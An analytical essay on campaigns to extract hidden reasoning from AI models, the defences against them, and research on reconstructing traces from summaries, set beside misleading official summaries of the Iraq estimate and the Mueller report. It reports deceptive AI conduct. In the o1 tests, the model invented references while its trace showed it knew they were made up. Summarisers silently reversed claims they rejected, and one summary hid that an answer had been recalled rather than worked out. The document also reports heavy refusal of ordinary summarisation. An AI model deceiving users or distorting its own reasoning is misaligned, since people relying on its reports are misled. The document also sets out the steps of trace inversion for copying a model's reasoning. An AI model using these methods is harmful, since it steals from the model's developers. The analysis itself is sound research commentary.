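OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a large effort that began in early July to extract reasoning from the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations.

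*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts. The count therefore doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

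OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Its post gave no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

Anthropic had already made a similar, slightly more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. This makes OpenAI's claim more plausible, but both companies compete with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check either account without the underlying records.

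China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar accusations from US agencies on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. It is widely used, and the think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI itself offers customers tools for it.

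Panfilov and colleagues found that when they began Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's, the style of Kimi's answer shifted towards Claude's, and in some cases the two answers were almost identical. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reported that the research suggested Moonshot might have found a way to take reasoning from American models. The researchers called this analysis exploratory, and it can't establish whether Moonshot did so, because Kimi could also have learned Claude's style from Claude's visible answers.

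### OpenAI's new defences

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes how the company has strengthened its defences. OpenAI tested them using six AI models that acted as attackers and changed tactics as they went. The models had only the information available to an outside user.

The attackers tried to extract reasoning that the model had written for earlier questions. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with the defences it had when OpenAI released it in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Their success rate for reasoning about the current question fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

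If real attackers did as well as the simulated ones, 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would have yielded about 8,600 traces in September and about 30 in November. OpenAI ran the tests itself. It also changed both the model and the defences between them, so the figures don't show which change caused the drop. A new kind of attack could also succeed more often than those tested.

The defences make some legitimate work harder. If a developer's software shortens or edits an earlier part of a conversation, the API now discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs the customer more money, and can make the answer worse. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that traces often show the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong, so hiding them lets the process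 run longer before anyone notices.

Anthropic introduced similar defences in October and said that people were then extracting between a tenth and less than a hundredth as much reasoning through its own platform as before. It said it wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and admitted that it charges for blocked requests. As 日本時事新聞 notes, OpenAI's report gives no figure for wrongly blocked requests. Without one, customers can't tell how much legitimate work OpenAI's new defences prevent.

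### Are exact traces worth more than summaries?

In its report, OpenAI also tested whether rivals who can already collect summaries would gain much from full traces. It had a model of the same class as Astra do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two copies of a weaker model, one on the reasoning summaries that users see and the other on the full traces, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning.

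The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. The reasoning limit is the most text, in weighted tokens, that the student could produce while working.

| Test | Reasoning limit | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
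| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 | After reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 13.6% |

Full traces were clearly more useful when the student had plenty of room to reason. When its reasoning length was tightly limited, the result reversed, perhaps because a student that has learned to reason at length reaches the limit before it finishes.

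The experiment somewhat supports the companies' claim that they hide traces for safety as well as profit. The teacher model was doing permitted, defensive work, yet the student model trained on its full traces became better at attacking software. A reviewer who checked each trace for dangerous content might have approved all of them.

### Writing a trace to fit the answer

Under the new defences, a rival sees only the model's answers and summaries. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) shows how to turn these into training material. The method, trace inversion, uses a helper model whose reasoning anyone can read.

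1. The helper solves thousands of problems, and another model writes a summary of each of its traces.
2. The researchers train an inversion model to work backwards, producing the helper's trace from the question, the answer and the summary.
3. They give the inversion model the answers and summaries of the model they want to copy, and it writes a long trace to fit each one. They then train a student on these invented traces.

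The same method would not work on most government secrets. A historian who has only the public summary of the port memo could write a convincing full version, but she would have to make up the clerk's name. A rival AI company doesn't need the exact words a model wrote, because an invented solution can teach a student to solve physics problems as long as its steps work.

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the invented traces resembled real ones by copying R1, the DeepSeek model whose reasoning is public. Their helper was a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. The invented traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 6,100 for R1's own, and scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap. Without the summaries, the score was 49. A model told to write out the reasoning, with no special training, scored between 35 and 38, so much of the overlap is ordinary vocabulary.

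### A smaller gain than it seems

The main result in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, came from copying a commercial OpenAI model. A student model trained on its visible output scored 56.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while one trained on invented traces scored 77.6%.

The student had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so trace inversion improved its score by 6.4 percentage points. The gap of almost 21 points is larger because training on the visible output had made the student worse. Training the student directly on an open model's traces raised its score to 79.8% and required no access to OpenAI's model.

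In a later version of the paper, the researchers copied a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, with different results. Invented traces gave 76.0%, against 72.2% for R1's own traces. The two tied at 43.7% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and R1's traces were better for programming. The researchers explain that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so a rival with free access to R1 would gain little by copying GPT-5.4 mini.

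The method is more useful when the rival has only a weak helper. With the 1.5-billion-parameter helper, students trained on the helper's own traces scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench, while those trained on traces invented from GPT-5.4 mini's output scored 73.2% and 31.6%. Rivals of a company whose model is far ahead of every open one are in a similar position, because they have no equally good free traces to learn from.

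### What a summary adds to an answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran the method without summaries, which helps separate what a summary reveals from what the answer reveals. The clearest comparison uses the weak helper with R1 as the target, because a strong helper could already solve many of the problems and the student might be learning from the helper instead.

| Student's training | MATH500 | JEEBench |
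|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Traces invented from R1's answers alone | 66.4% | 29.7% |
| Traces invented from R1's answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The summaries raised the student's MATH500 score by 5.4 points, or 27 more correct answers out of 500, but this only brought it back to roughly its starting score. Even R1's real traces improved the student by just one point, so this test could show little benefit.

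On JEEBench, which is more informative, training on R1's real traces raised the student's score by 15.4 points. Traces invented with the summaries produced about half that gain, and traces invented without them produced about a tenth. For this student and this test, most of the gain the rival copied came from the summaries.

Two features of the experiment probably helped the rival. DeepSeek had trained the weak helper on R1's output, so its reasoning would already resemble R1's. R1 also doesn't come with summaries, so the researchers had a model write them in the style of OpenAI's. These were typically more than 500 tokens long, and a two-sentence summary would presumably reveal less.

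The advantage was smaller with real summaries from GPT-5.4 mini and the stronger R1 as the helper. The summaries raised the student's score from 71.8% to 76.0% on MATH500 and from 41.6% to 43.7% on JEEBench. They therefore reveal something beyond the answers, but how much they reveal depends on what the rival already has.

The student's score also depended on the number of questions. With 5,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, it scored 67.0% on MATH500, lower than before training, but with 15,000 it reached 80.8%. Collecting answers and summaries for 10,000 questions cost about $173, which would not deter a company that can afford to train its own models.

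### When a rough copy is good enough

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests of this kind stop too early, because a serious rival would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as AI companies commonly do with their own models.

They used a simpler method than Zhang and colleagues. They had a weak off-the-shelf model, with no special training, expand the summaries and answers into longer traces. They then trained a small student model on these traces and gave it reinforcement learning in mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, they also had the full hidden traces. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded summaries did about as well as those trained on the real traces.

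A rough trace can be enough because it only needs to give the student some chance of success. Imitating traces widens the range of problems that the student can solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the successful attempts until the student solves those problems reliably.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that full traces kept an advantage of 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI trained its student on the summaries as users see them, which works poorly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a student directly on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, its score on MATH500 fell to 19.8%. OpenAI may therefore have underestimated what a rival could gain by expanding summaries first.

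However, Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, with student models of up to 3 billion parameters. OpenAI tested long cybersecurity tasks, which are closer to the abilities that worry governments. A fairer test would train student models on expanded summaries of the reasoning from those tasks and compare them with models trained on the full traces.

Companies could try to make their output harder to learn from, for example with antidistillation sampling, which alters a model's text so that a student model trained on it performs badly. Javaheri and colleagues found that the damage to the student mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning, even at settings that reduced the original model's accuracy by 10% or 30%. The alterations also harmed honest readers, as random noise in a written summary does.

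Leaving steps out of the summary has the same drawback. A pharmacist checking a dose and a rival collecting medical reasoning would both want the sentence about the patient's kidneys. Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of weakening each reply. OpenAI already does some of this and says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. If it withheld all summaries, the pharmacist would lose her only view of the reasoning, while a rival with a strong helper could still learn a good deal from the answers.

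## Two official summaries that misled: Iraq in 2002 and the Mueller report in 2019

A summary can protect every secret in its source and still mislead people who rely on it. In October 2002 the US government published a White Paper on Iraq's weapons that closely followed a secret intelligence estimate but left out many of the analysts' doubts. In March 2019 Attorney General William Barr published a four-page account of Robert Mueller's confidential report, and Mueller objected within days. The government has since released much of both originals, so outsiders can compare them with the summaries.

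### The estimate and the White Paper

A National Intelligence Estimate is supposed to be the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The agencies issued one on Iraq's weapons on 1 October 2002, days before Congress voted on authorising war. On 4 October the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified White Paper on the same subject, which the agencies also intended as a public version of the estimate.

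The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents side by side. Both list their main conclusions as "key judgments", in almost the same layout. The table shows the main differences. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
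| WMD programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents, "probably including" those four |
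| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some" agents and could quickly make more | "Iraq has some" agents and could quickly make more, for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
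| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of a uranium programme; the Energy Department thinks the tubes are probably not part of it | Most specialists think the tubes are for enriching uranium; "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; the Air Force disagrees in a footnote | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons; no footnote |

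The White Paper kept most of the estimate's uses of "probably", which show how likely something is, but dropped "we judge" and "we assess", which mark a statement as an inference. It also stated that Iraq probably had a few hundred tons of chemical agents without including the estimate's caveat that the agencies had "little specific information" about them.

The line about concealment may have changed the most. In the estimate, the agencies admitted that they could see only part of Iraq's weapons programs and gave Iraqi deception as the reason. The White Paper stated the deception as fact. That hid a weakness in the reasoning, because the agencies would also have seen little if Iraq had little to hide.

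The White Paper added the reference to attacks on the American homeland. The estimate covered such attacks in a separate judgment about when Iraq might use its weapons. It predicted that Iraq would attempt them if it feared an imminent attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. The White Paper omitted that judgment, so the public read about the threat without these conditions.

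### Experts who became "some"

Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, where the intelligence agencies' nuclear experts worked, and the State Department's intelligence bureau both thought this was probably wrong. The White Paper referred to these two departments only as "some" specialists, so a reader might not have realised that the dissenters were more than a few analysts and included the people who knew most about the subject.

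The Air Force's intelligence staff, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, argued in its footnote that the small size of Iraq's new drone strongly suggested a reconnaissance role. The White Paper hints at this disagreement only in the phrase "most analysts".

The White Paper also states, "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons." The State Department's bureau had not found a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire them. Both statements could be true if "seeking" only meant that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but few readers would have thought to question the word's meaning.

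### Mistakes that the White Paper inherited

If the White Paper had kept every hedge and footnote from the estimate, it would have given a more honest account of the uncertainty but still pointed readers to the wrong conclusion. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's central judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. American forces found no weapons of mass destruction after the invasion.

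Some hedges were missing from the estimate's key judgments before anyone edited the White Paper. The unqualified statement that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons" appears in the key judgments of both documents. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that this sentence should have included caveats from the body of the estimate. An analyst at the State Department's bureau said more time would have let the key judgments "better reflect what was in the back of the book", and worried that many readers read no further than the key judgments.

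The estimate was also misleading about the tubes. The "most agencies" it cited included two that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that do were split two against two. Even officials cleared to read the estimate could have mistaken this split for a clear majority.

The information therefore passed through at least two summaries, and each made it sound more certain. The analysts worked under unusual time pressure, and several said they would have corrected the wording with more time. But most of them said their main conclusions would have stayed the same, and the committee did not blame the deadline for the estimate's fundamental flaws.

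### The officials' explanations

Work on the White Paper began before work on the estimate it was supposed to reflect. A committee of senior White House and agency officials asked for the paper in May 2002, and an analyst wrote an early draft that month. In September, senators asked for a classified estimate. By then the staff working on the White Paper thought its summary was weak, so they adapted the estimate's key judgments for public use.

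The official in charge said he had told the drafters to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons. He did not know whether the paper would appear under the intelligence agencies' name, and if it didn't, readers would not know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything under it was a judgment.

This plausibly explains how the change began, but not why nobody replaced the missing hedges with others. A 1998 White Paper on the same subject used "we" only once but still included "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". CIA analysts also told the committee that they would have preferred "we judge" in a sentence of the estimate that lacked it, so they saw the phrase as more than a matter of style. An AI company that told its summariser to write impersonally could lose a model's "I think" in the same way.

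Officials had a security reason for leaving out the names of agencies that disagreed. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use rockets as a cover story. That reason might justify omitting the Air Force's view of the drones, but it is a poor reason for hiding the Energy Department's name, because the White Paper already said that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons.

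According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither the Director of Central Intelligence nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had added the homeland phrase.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice-chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", making Iraq seem more dangerous. The direction of the changes is a useful test, since edits made purely for style should sometimes make a threat sound smaller. A few did, as the White Paper's wording was less certain than the estimate's about which chemical agents Iraq was making, and it did not call the tubes "compelling evidence". But these exceptions are small compared with the doubts and dissents that the White Paper left out.

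The committee found no evidence that the administration had pressured analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but that leaves open why the public version came out as it did. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados treats the early drafts of the White Paper as part of a campaign to build support for an invasion. The timing fits his view, but it doesn't show that anyone removed a particular hedge in order to deceive.

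### Four pages about a 448-page report

Mueller, a special counsel, spent almost two years investigating Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election and whether President Trump had obstructed the investigation. He gave his report to Barr on Friday 22 March 2019. That Sunday, Barr sent Congress a letter about the report's "principal conclusions", and the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) made the letter public.

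Barr quoted Mueller as writing that the investigation "did not establish" that members of the Trump campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government. The quotation is accurate, but it is only the last 23 words of a 62-word sentence in the report's *Executive Summary to Volume I*. In the part Barr left out, Mueller wrote that the Russian government thought it would benefit from a Trump presidency and worked to bring one about, and that the campaign expected to benefit from information that Russia stole and released. Barr's letter does not mention either finding. The only sign of the cut is a pair of square brackets around the first character of the quotation.

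Other parts of the letter were less one-sided. Barr described the Russian hacking and the criminal charges that followed, and mentioned "multiple offers" of help to the campaign from people with links to Russia.

The finding became stronger as people repeated it. Mueller wrote that he had not established a conspiracy, which Barr paraphrased by saying the investigation "did not find" one. BuzzFeed News, attributing the claim to Barr, then used the headline "Robert Mueller Found That The Trump Campaign Did Not Conspire With Russia", which turned a failure to establish a conspiracy into a finding that there was none. In April, Barr told reporters there was "no evidence" that the campaign had colluded in the hacking.

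Mueller had reported finding no evidence that Americans conspired with the Russian organisation behind a social media campaign. He was more guarded about the Trump campaign's contacts with Russians, where he had found "numerous links" but not enough evidence for criminal charges. Barr's letter left out Mueller's warning that his account was not always complete because some witnesses had lied and others had deleted messages.

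Barr reported that Mueller had reached no conclusion on obstruction of justice, and he quoted the report's statement that it "does not exonerate" the President. He did not give Mueller's main reason for not reaching one. The Justice Department holds that prosecutors cannot charge a sitting president, and Mueller thought it would be unfair to accuse someone who could not be tried. Barr also omitted Mueller's statement that he would have cleared the President if the facts had allowed it.

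Without these passages, a reader could easily think Mueller had found the evidence too evenly balanced to decide. Barr then wrote that the decision was now his and that the evidence was not sufficient to establish a crime.

### Mueller's objection and Barr's defence

Mueller (2019) wrote to Barr on 27 March that Barr's letter "did not fully capture the context, nature, and substance" of the special counsel's work, and that the public was now confused about critical aspects of the results. He reminded Barr that his office had sent him the introductions and executive summaries for both volumes of the report on 25 March, with the passages that might need to stay secret already marked. He asked Barr to release these documents at once.

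Barr refused. In another letter to Congress on 29 March, he complained that people had mistaken his earlier four-page letter for a summary of the whole report. He said it had given only the "principal conclusions", or the "bottom line", and that the public would soon be able to read the report. He did not think summarising the full report or releasing it in pieces would be in the public interest.

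A bottom line differs from a full summary, just as a jury's verdict differs from an account of the trial. But the bottom line on obstruction was that Mueller had chosen not to reach a verdict, and readers could not understand that choice without his reasons. Barr's objection to releasing the report in pieces is also hard to accept, because his own letter was the first piece. Mueller's summaries would have been a second piece, written by the people who knew the report best.

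The public waited 25 days for the report. Barr released a redacted version on 18 April, after holding a press conference about it. Each redaction carried a label, such as "Harm to Ongoing Matter" or "Personal Privacy", so readers could see where text was missing and why. Reporters could now print the full 62-word sentence, as the Missoula Current did in *Mueller invites Congress to decide whether Trump obstructed justice*.

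### The judge who read the redacted passages

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, and the BuzzFeed journalist Jason Leopold sued for the full text of the Mueller report. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice* (2020), Judge Reggie Walton decided he couldn't give the department's sworn statement the usual weight until he had read the redacted passages himself.

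Walton wrote in March 2020 that Barr had "distorted the findings" and shown a "lack of candor". He questioned whether Barr had made a "calculated attempt" to influence public debate in the President's favour. The redactions the department defended in court matched those made under Barr's guidance, so Walton suspected they might serve the same purpose. The department replied that the accusations of bad faith were speculative. Walton answered that a judge who is uneasy may read a document in private without first finding bad faith.

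One of Walton's criticisms goes too far. He wrote that Barr had failed to disclose that Mueller made no "traditional prosecutorial judgment" and did not exonerate the President, but Barr's letter contains both points. Walton is right that Barr left out Mueller's explanation.

The department gave Walton the unredacted report on 30 March. He listed his questions about the redactions in a spreadsheet, received written answers under seal, and questioned the department at a hearing that the other side did not attend. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued his opinion on 30 September. By then, the department had already released a substantial amount of text that it had earlier withheld.

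Walton upheld most of the remaining redactions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's digest of the ruling, *Elec. Priv. Info. Ctr. v. DOJ* (2020), he approved those that protected grand jury evidence, intelligence methods, privacy and law enforcement. He rejected the department's use of the privilege for internal deliberation because the passages explained decisions Mueller had already made. The department could still withhold, on privacy grounds, the names of people Mueller had not charged.

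On 2 November 2020, the day before the presidential election, the department released the passages Walton had ordered it to disclose. The campaign group EPIC reports that he ordered several more disclosures in January 2022, after Leopold and BuzzFeed won an appeal.

Most of the redactions were lawful, so Walton's suspicion about them proved largely wrong. But Barr's letter had misled people, and it damaged the department's case because the department lost the trust that judges normally give to an agency's account of a secret document.

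### The memo behind the letter

Barr had written that he reached his view on obstruction after consulting department officials. Another lawsuit concerned a memo those officials had written for him. The department told the court it could withhold the memo because the memo was part of its deliberations about whether to charge the President.

Judge Amy Berman Jackson read the memo and found that the Justice Department had never considered bringing a charge, the ABA Journal reports. According to Law & Crime, she concluded that the memo's real purpose was to advise Barr on whether to "offer a public opinion" about the strength of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2022 that the department had to release the memo. The judges called their decision narrow and said agencies could still withhold drafts about public messaging (WHYY's *Panel rules Barr's Justice Department improperly withheld memo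 in Russia probe*).

Jackson caught this mistake only because she compared the department's description with the memo. The description would have looked reasonable to anyone who had not read the memo. The same is true of an entry in a redaction log, which is a very short summary of something the reader can't see.

### Selective declassification

In *Spinning Secrets*, Dudding defines selective declassification as an intentionally misleading practice in which someone with the authority to do so declassifies a limited set of material and shares it with a chosen audience to serve a political goal. Her other examples are documents from the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, released under President Obama, and applications to monitor the Trump adviser Carter Page, released under President Trump.

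She counts the White Paper as a case, but her account is slightly too harsh. She writes that it removed all the dissents, but it kept the disagreement about the tubes without naming the dissenters. Her definition also requires an intention to mislead, which the Senate committee did not establish. The public needed the missing caveats whatever the motive for removing them, so intention matters more for assigning blame than for judging the summary.

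Barr's letter doesn't strictly fit the definition either, because much of what he withheld was secret under grand jury rules rather than classified. But the effect was similar, because one official had access to the whole source, chose what to release, and could use its authority to support his account of it.

Dudding argues that misleading information is worse than silence, because people tend to keep believing it after a correction, especially if it suits their politics. Dudding is probably right that such beliefs persist, but a defender of selective releases could argue that in a secretive system any disclosure is better than none, because others can correct a misleading one later. A written public summary gives critics something definite to compare with the source, which made both of these summaries easier to discredit.

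### What later releases repaired

Most sentences in the two summaries would pass a fact-check against their sources, but the summaries misled readers in other ways. Releasing the sources corrected some of the false impressions better than others.

| How the summary misled | Example | What releasing the source repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedges | The White Paper omits "little specific information" | The wording, from 2003. Hedges missing from the estimate's own key judgments needed the fuller release of 2004 |
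| Lost dissent | The Energy Department becomes "some" | Readers could see who disagreed, but only after the invasion |
| Partial quotation | Barr quotes the end of Mueller's sentence | Everything, as soon as readers had the full sentence |
| Selection | Barr omits Mueller's reasons for not judging the President | Nearly everything in April 2019, and more between 2020 and 2022 |
| Being first | Barr's account stands alone for 25 days | Very little |

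Partial quotation is the easiest distortion to correct because one sentence is enough to show it. Selective omission is harder because a reader has to check the whole source to find what the summary left out. If the source is redacted, outside readers cannot be sure they have found everything.

The release that restored the White Paper's hedges was also selective. In July 2003 a former diplomat publicly challenged the government's case about Iraq's weapons. President Bush soon declassified the estimate's eight pages of key judgments, and Dudding says this helped to answer the diplomat. The public did not get the rest until 2004, and it was heavily redacted. By then the war was well under way, and it was too late for a correction to affect the vote that had authorised it.

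The Senate committee seems to have understood the advantage of being first. According to the National Security Archive (2004), it kept its conclusions about the White Paper from the CIA's reviewers until it published its report, so that nobody could publish or spin them first. Barr could have given up that advantage by publishing Mueller's summaries with his letter or shortly afterwards. The summaries were ready, and Mueller had said they met the legal requirements for release.

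Users of reasoning models are in a worse position than Barr's readers. The fuller document followed the summary after 25 days in Barr's case and after two years in Iraq's, but users usually get only the summary of a model's reasoning. At Anthropic, the reasoning model never receives the summary, so it can't object to it as Mueller objected to Barr's.

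## What reasoning summaries leave out or change

Reporters could eventually compare Barr's letter with Mueller's report. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues similarly compared 33 reasoning summaries with some of the hidden traces they had recovered, and found a few clear faults. But even a perfect summary can mislead, because the trace often omits something that influenced the model's answer.

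### Thirty-three summaries and their traces

On programming problems, the summaries of Claude's reasoning were about a fifth as long as the traces. Summaries are meant to be shorter, so the researchers also checked how the content had changed. They compared 18 summaries from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol with the traces, using problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. Language models flagged suspicious differences, and the researchers then read every pair themselves.

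In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model wrote down the answer before working it out. One trace contains the words "known answer", which suggests that the answer came from the model's training text. This matters to readers because a model that has memorized an answer may be unable to solve a new problem of the same kind. Eight of the nine summaries made clear that the answer came first.

The ninth summary, of a geometry problem about a rectangle inside a circle, differs from its trace in one phrase. Both open with the answer, 293, and then give the same calculation, but the trace introduces it with "Let me verify by computing" and the summary with "Let me set up coordinates". The original phrase shows that the model was checking an answer it already had. The replacement makes the calculation look like the source of the answer. This is a mild fault, because an alert reader might still wonder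 where the 293 at the start of the summary came from.

Another Opus summary stated a guess as fact. The problem asks for the area of a region in the form a√b, and then for the sum of a and b. In the trace, the model recalled that the sum was 510 and wondered whether the area was 225√3/2. It then dropped that idea and calculated the area as 507√3, which matches the recalled sum because 507 + 3 = 510. The summary gives 225√3/2 as the area, without the question mark, and later also gives 507√3.

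The White Paper on Iraq lost its hedges in much the same way. Here a careful reader could tell which area to discard, because 225 and 3 don't add up to 510. A pharmacist who found two different doses in a summary might have no similar way to tell which one was wrong.

The worst of the three faulty summaries came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem involves sorting twelve letters into random pairs, and the trace is a dense count of the possibilities. The model found 1,920 favourable pairings out of 10,395, reduced the fraction to 128/693, and ended with a few lines on presenting the answer. The summary covers only those last lines. It describes the request for a step-by-step approach as "a great way to clarify things" and contains no mathematics.

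Panfilov and colleagues think one would expect these faults when a weaker model summarises a stronger model's work. That is plausible, but outsiders don't know what instructions the summarisers had, and bad instructions could cause the same faults.

Three faults in 33 summaries is also a very rough measure. In a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 24%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers kept only traces whose recovered length came within 5% of the length the company reported. They had also reconstructed the traces with other models, which could have changed a phrase such as "Let me verify by computing". A reconstruction error is much less likely to explain the missing count of letter pairs.

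### What OpenAI tested for

OpenAI's early tests of its summarisers looked instead for material that summaries shouldn't contain. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company trained the summariser not to produce content that its rules forbid. It then gave an early version of o1 a standard set of harmful requests and found that in 0.06% of responses, the summary contained forbidden content but the answer didn't. The company also checked whether summaries improperly repeated training text and found no examples.

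OpenAI ran similar tests on the summarisers for later models. The *Deep research system card* describes standard safety tests of a separate copy of o3-mini, which had its own instructions and summarised a research tool's reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that the summariser for o3 and o4-mini stayed within the rules 95% of the time on its standard set of harmful requests. The 0.06% for o1 counted only forbidden content that was missing from the answer, so the two figures don't show that summarisers had become worse.

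These tests check whether a summary is safe. The summary with no mathematics would pass them, as would one that left out every doubt in the trace.

The o1 card also shows why such omissions matter. OpenAI had a second model read 102,443 traces and answers from the early version of o1 to look for deception. In 43 cases (only 0.04%), the model had made something up and the trace contained evidence that it knew. This happened mostly when someone asked for references that the model couldn't look up. In these cases, the trace contained what the user most needed to know. A summary about "gathering relevant papers" that left this out would have made the invented references more convincing.

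### Summarisers that correct their source

A language model may also change a text because it disagrees with the content. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an official research report. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which the model would accept in one and reject in the other. The researchers asked 22 model versions to summarise the documents and measured how much less accurately each one reported the claims it rejected.

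Every model was less likely to report a claim as written if it rejected the claim, by 4 to 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting about 99% of accepted claims as written but only 67% of rejected ones. Some changes were small, such as replacing "confirmed" with "claims". In the most serious cases, the summary reversed the source without warning, so a report that a treatment was dangerous might become a report that it was safe.

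Much of the problem came from preference training, in which a developer trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The open model Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6% of the rejected claims about safety and social topics before this stage and 47% after it. Claude rarely did this. It refused to summarise nearly half of the documents with such claims, which is unhelpful but at least obvious to the reader.

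The scoring was strict because the researchers counted changing "the report confirmed" to "the report claims" as a failure, even though many editors would prefer "claims" when the report is false. Reasoning traces also seldom look like official reports of false findings.

Reasoning traces contain mistakes, and a summariser might correct them. Suppose a model misremembers the level of kidney function below which a patient needs a lower dose, and so recommends too much. A summariser that knows the right level might put it in the summary. A pharmacist would then see sound reasoning and a dose that doesn't follow from it, and might trust the dose because the reasoning looks right. Changing the model's instructions did not solve the problem in Zahraei and colleagues' tests. They didn't test summaries of traces, though, so such corrections are a risk to look for and not an established fault.

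Readers may also find a bad summary hard to recognise. In Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and for the amount of useful information, but GPT and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence.

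These gaps are modest, newer models may have narrowed them, and no person could summarise traces fast enough for a waiting customer. Still, the result suggests that readers who judge a summary by how well it reads will overrate it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Better summarisers could prevent all these faults, but they could not correct a trace that gives the wrong reason for an answer. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models a set of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. Some problems omitted a fact that the proof needed, so the correct answer was that the statement could not be proved.

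DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose traces are public, got 91 of these problems right, but only 11% of the traces correctly named the missing fact. An accurate summary of any of the other traces would have given the reader a bad explanation for a correct answer.

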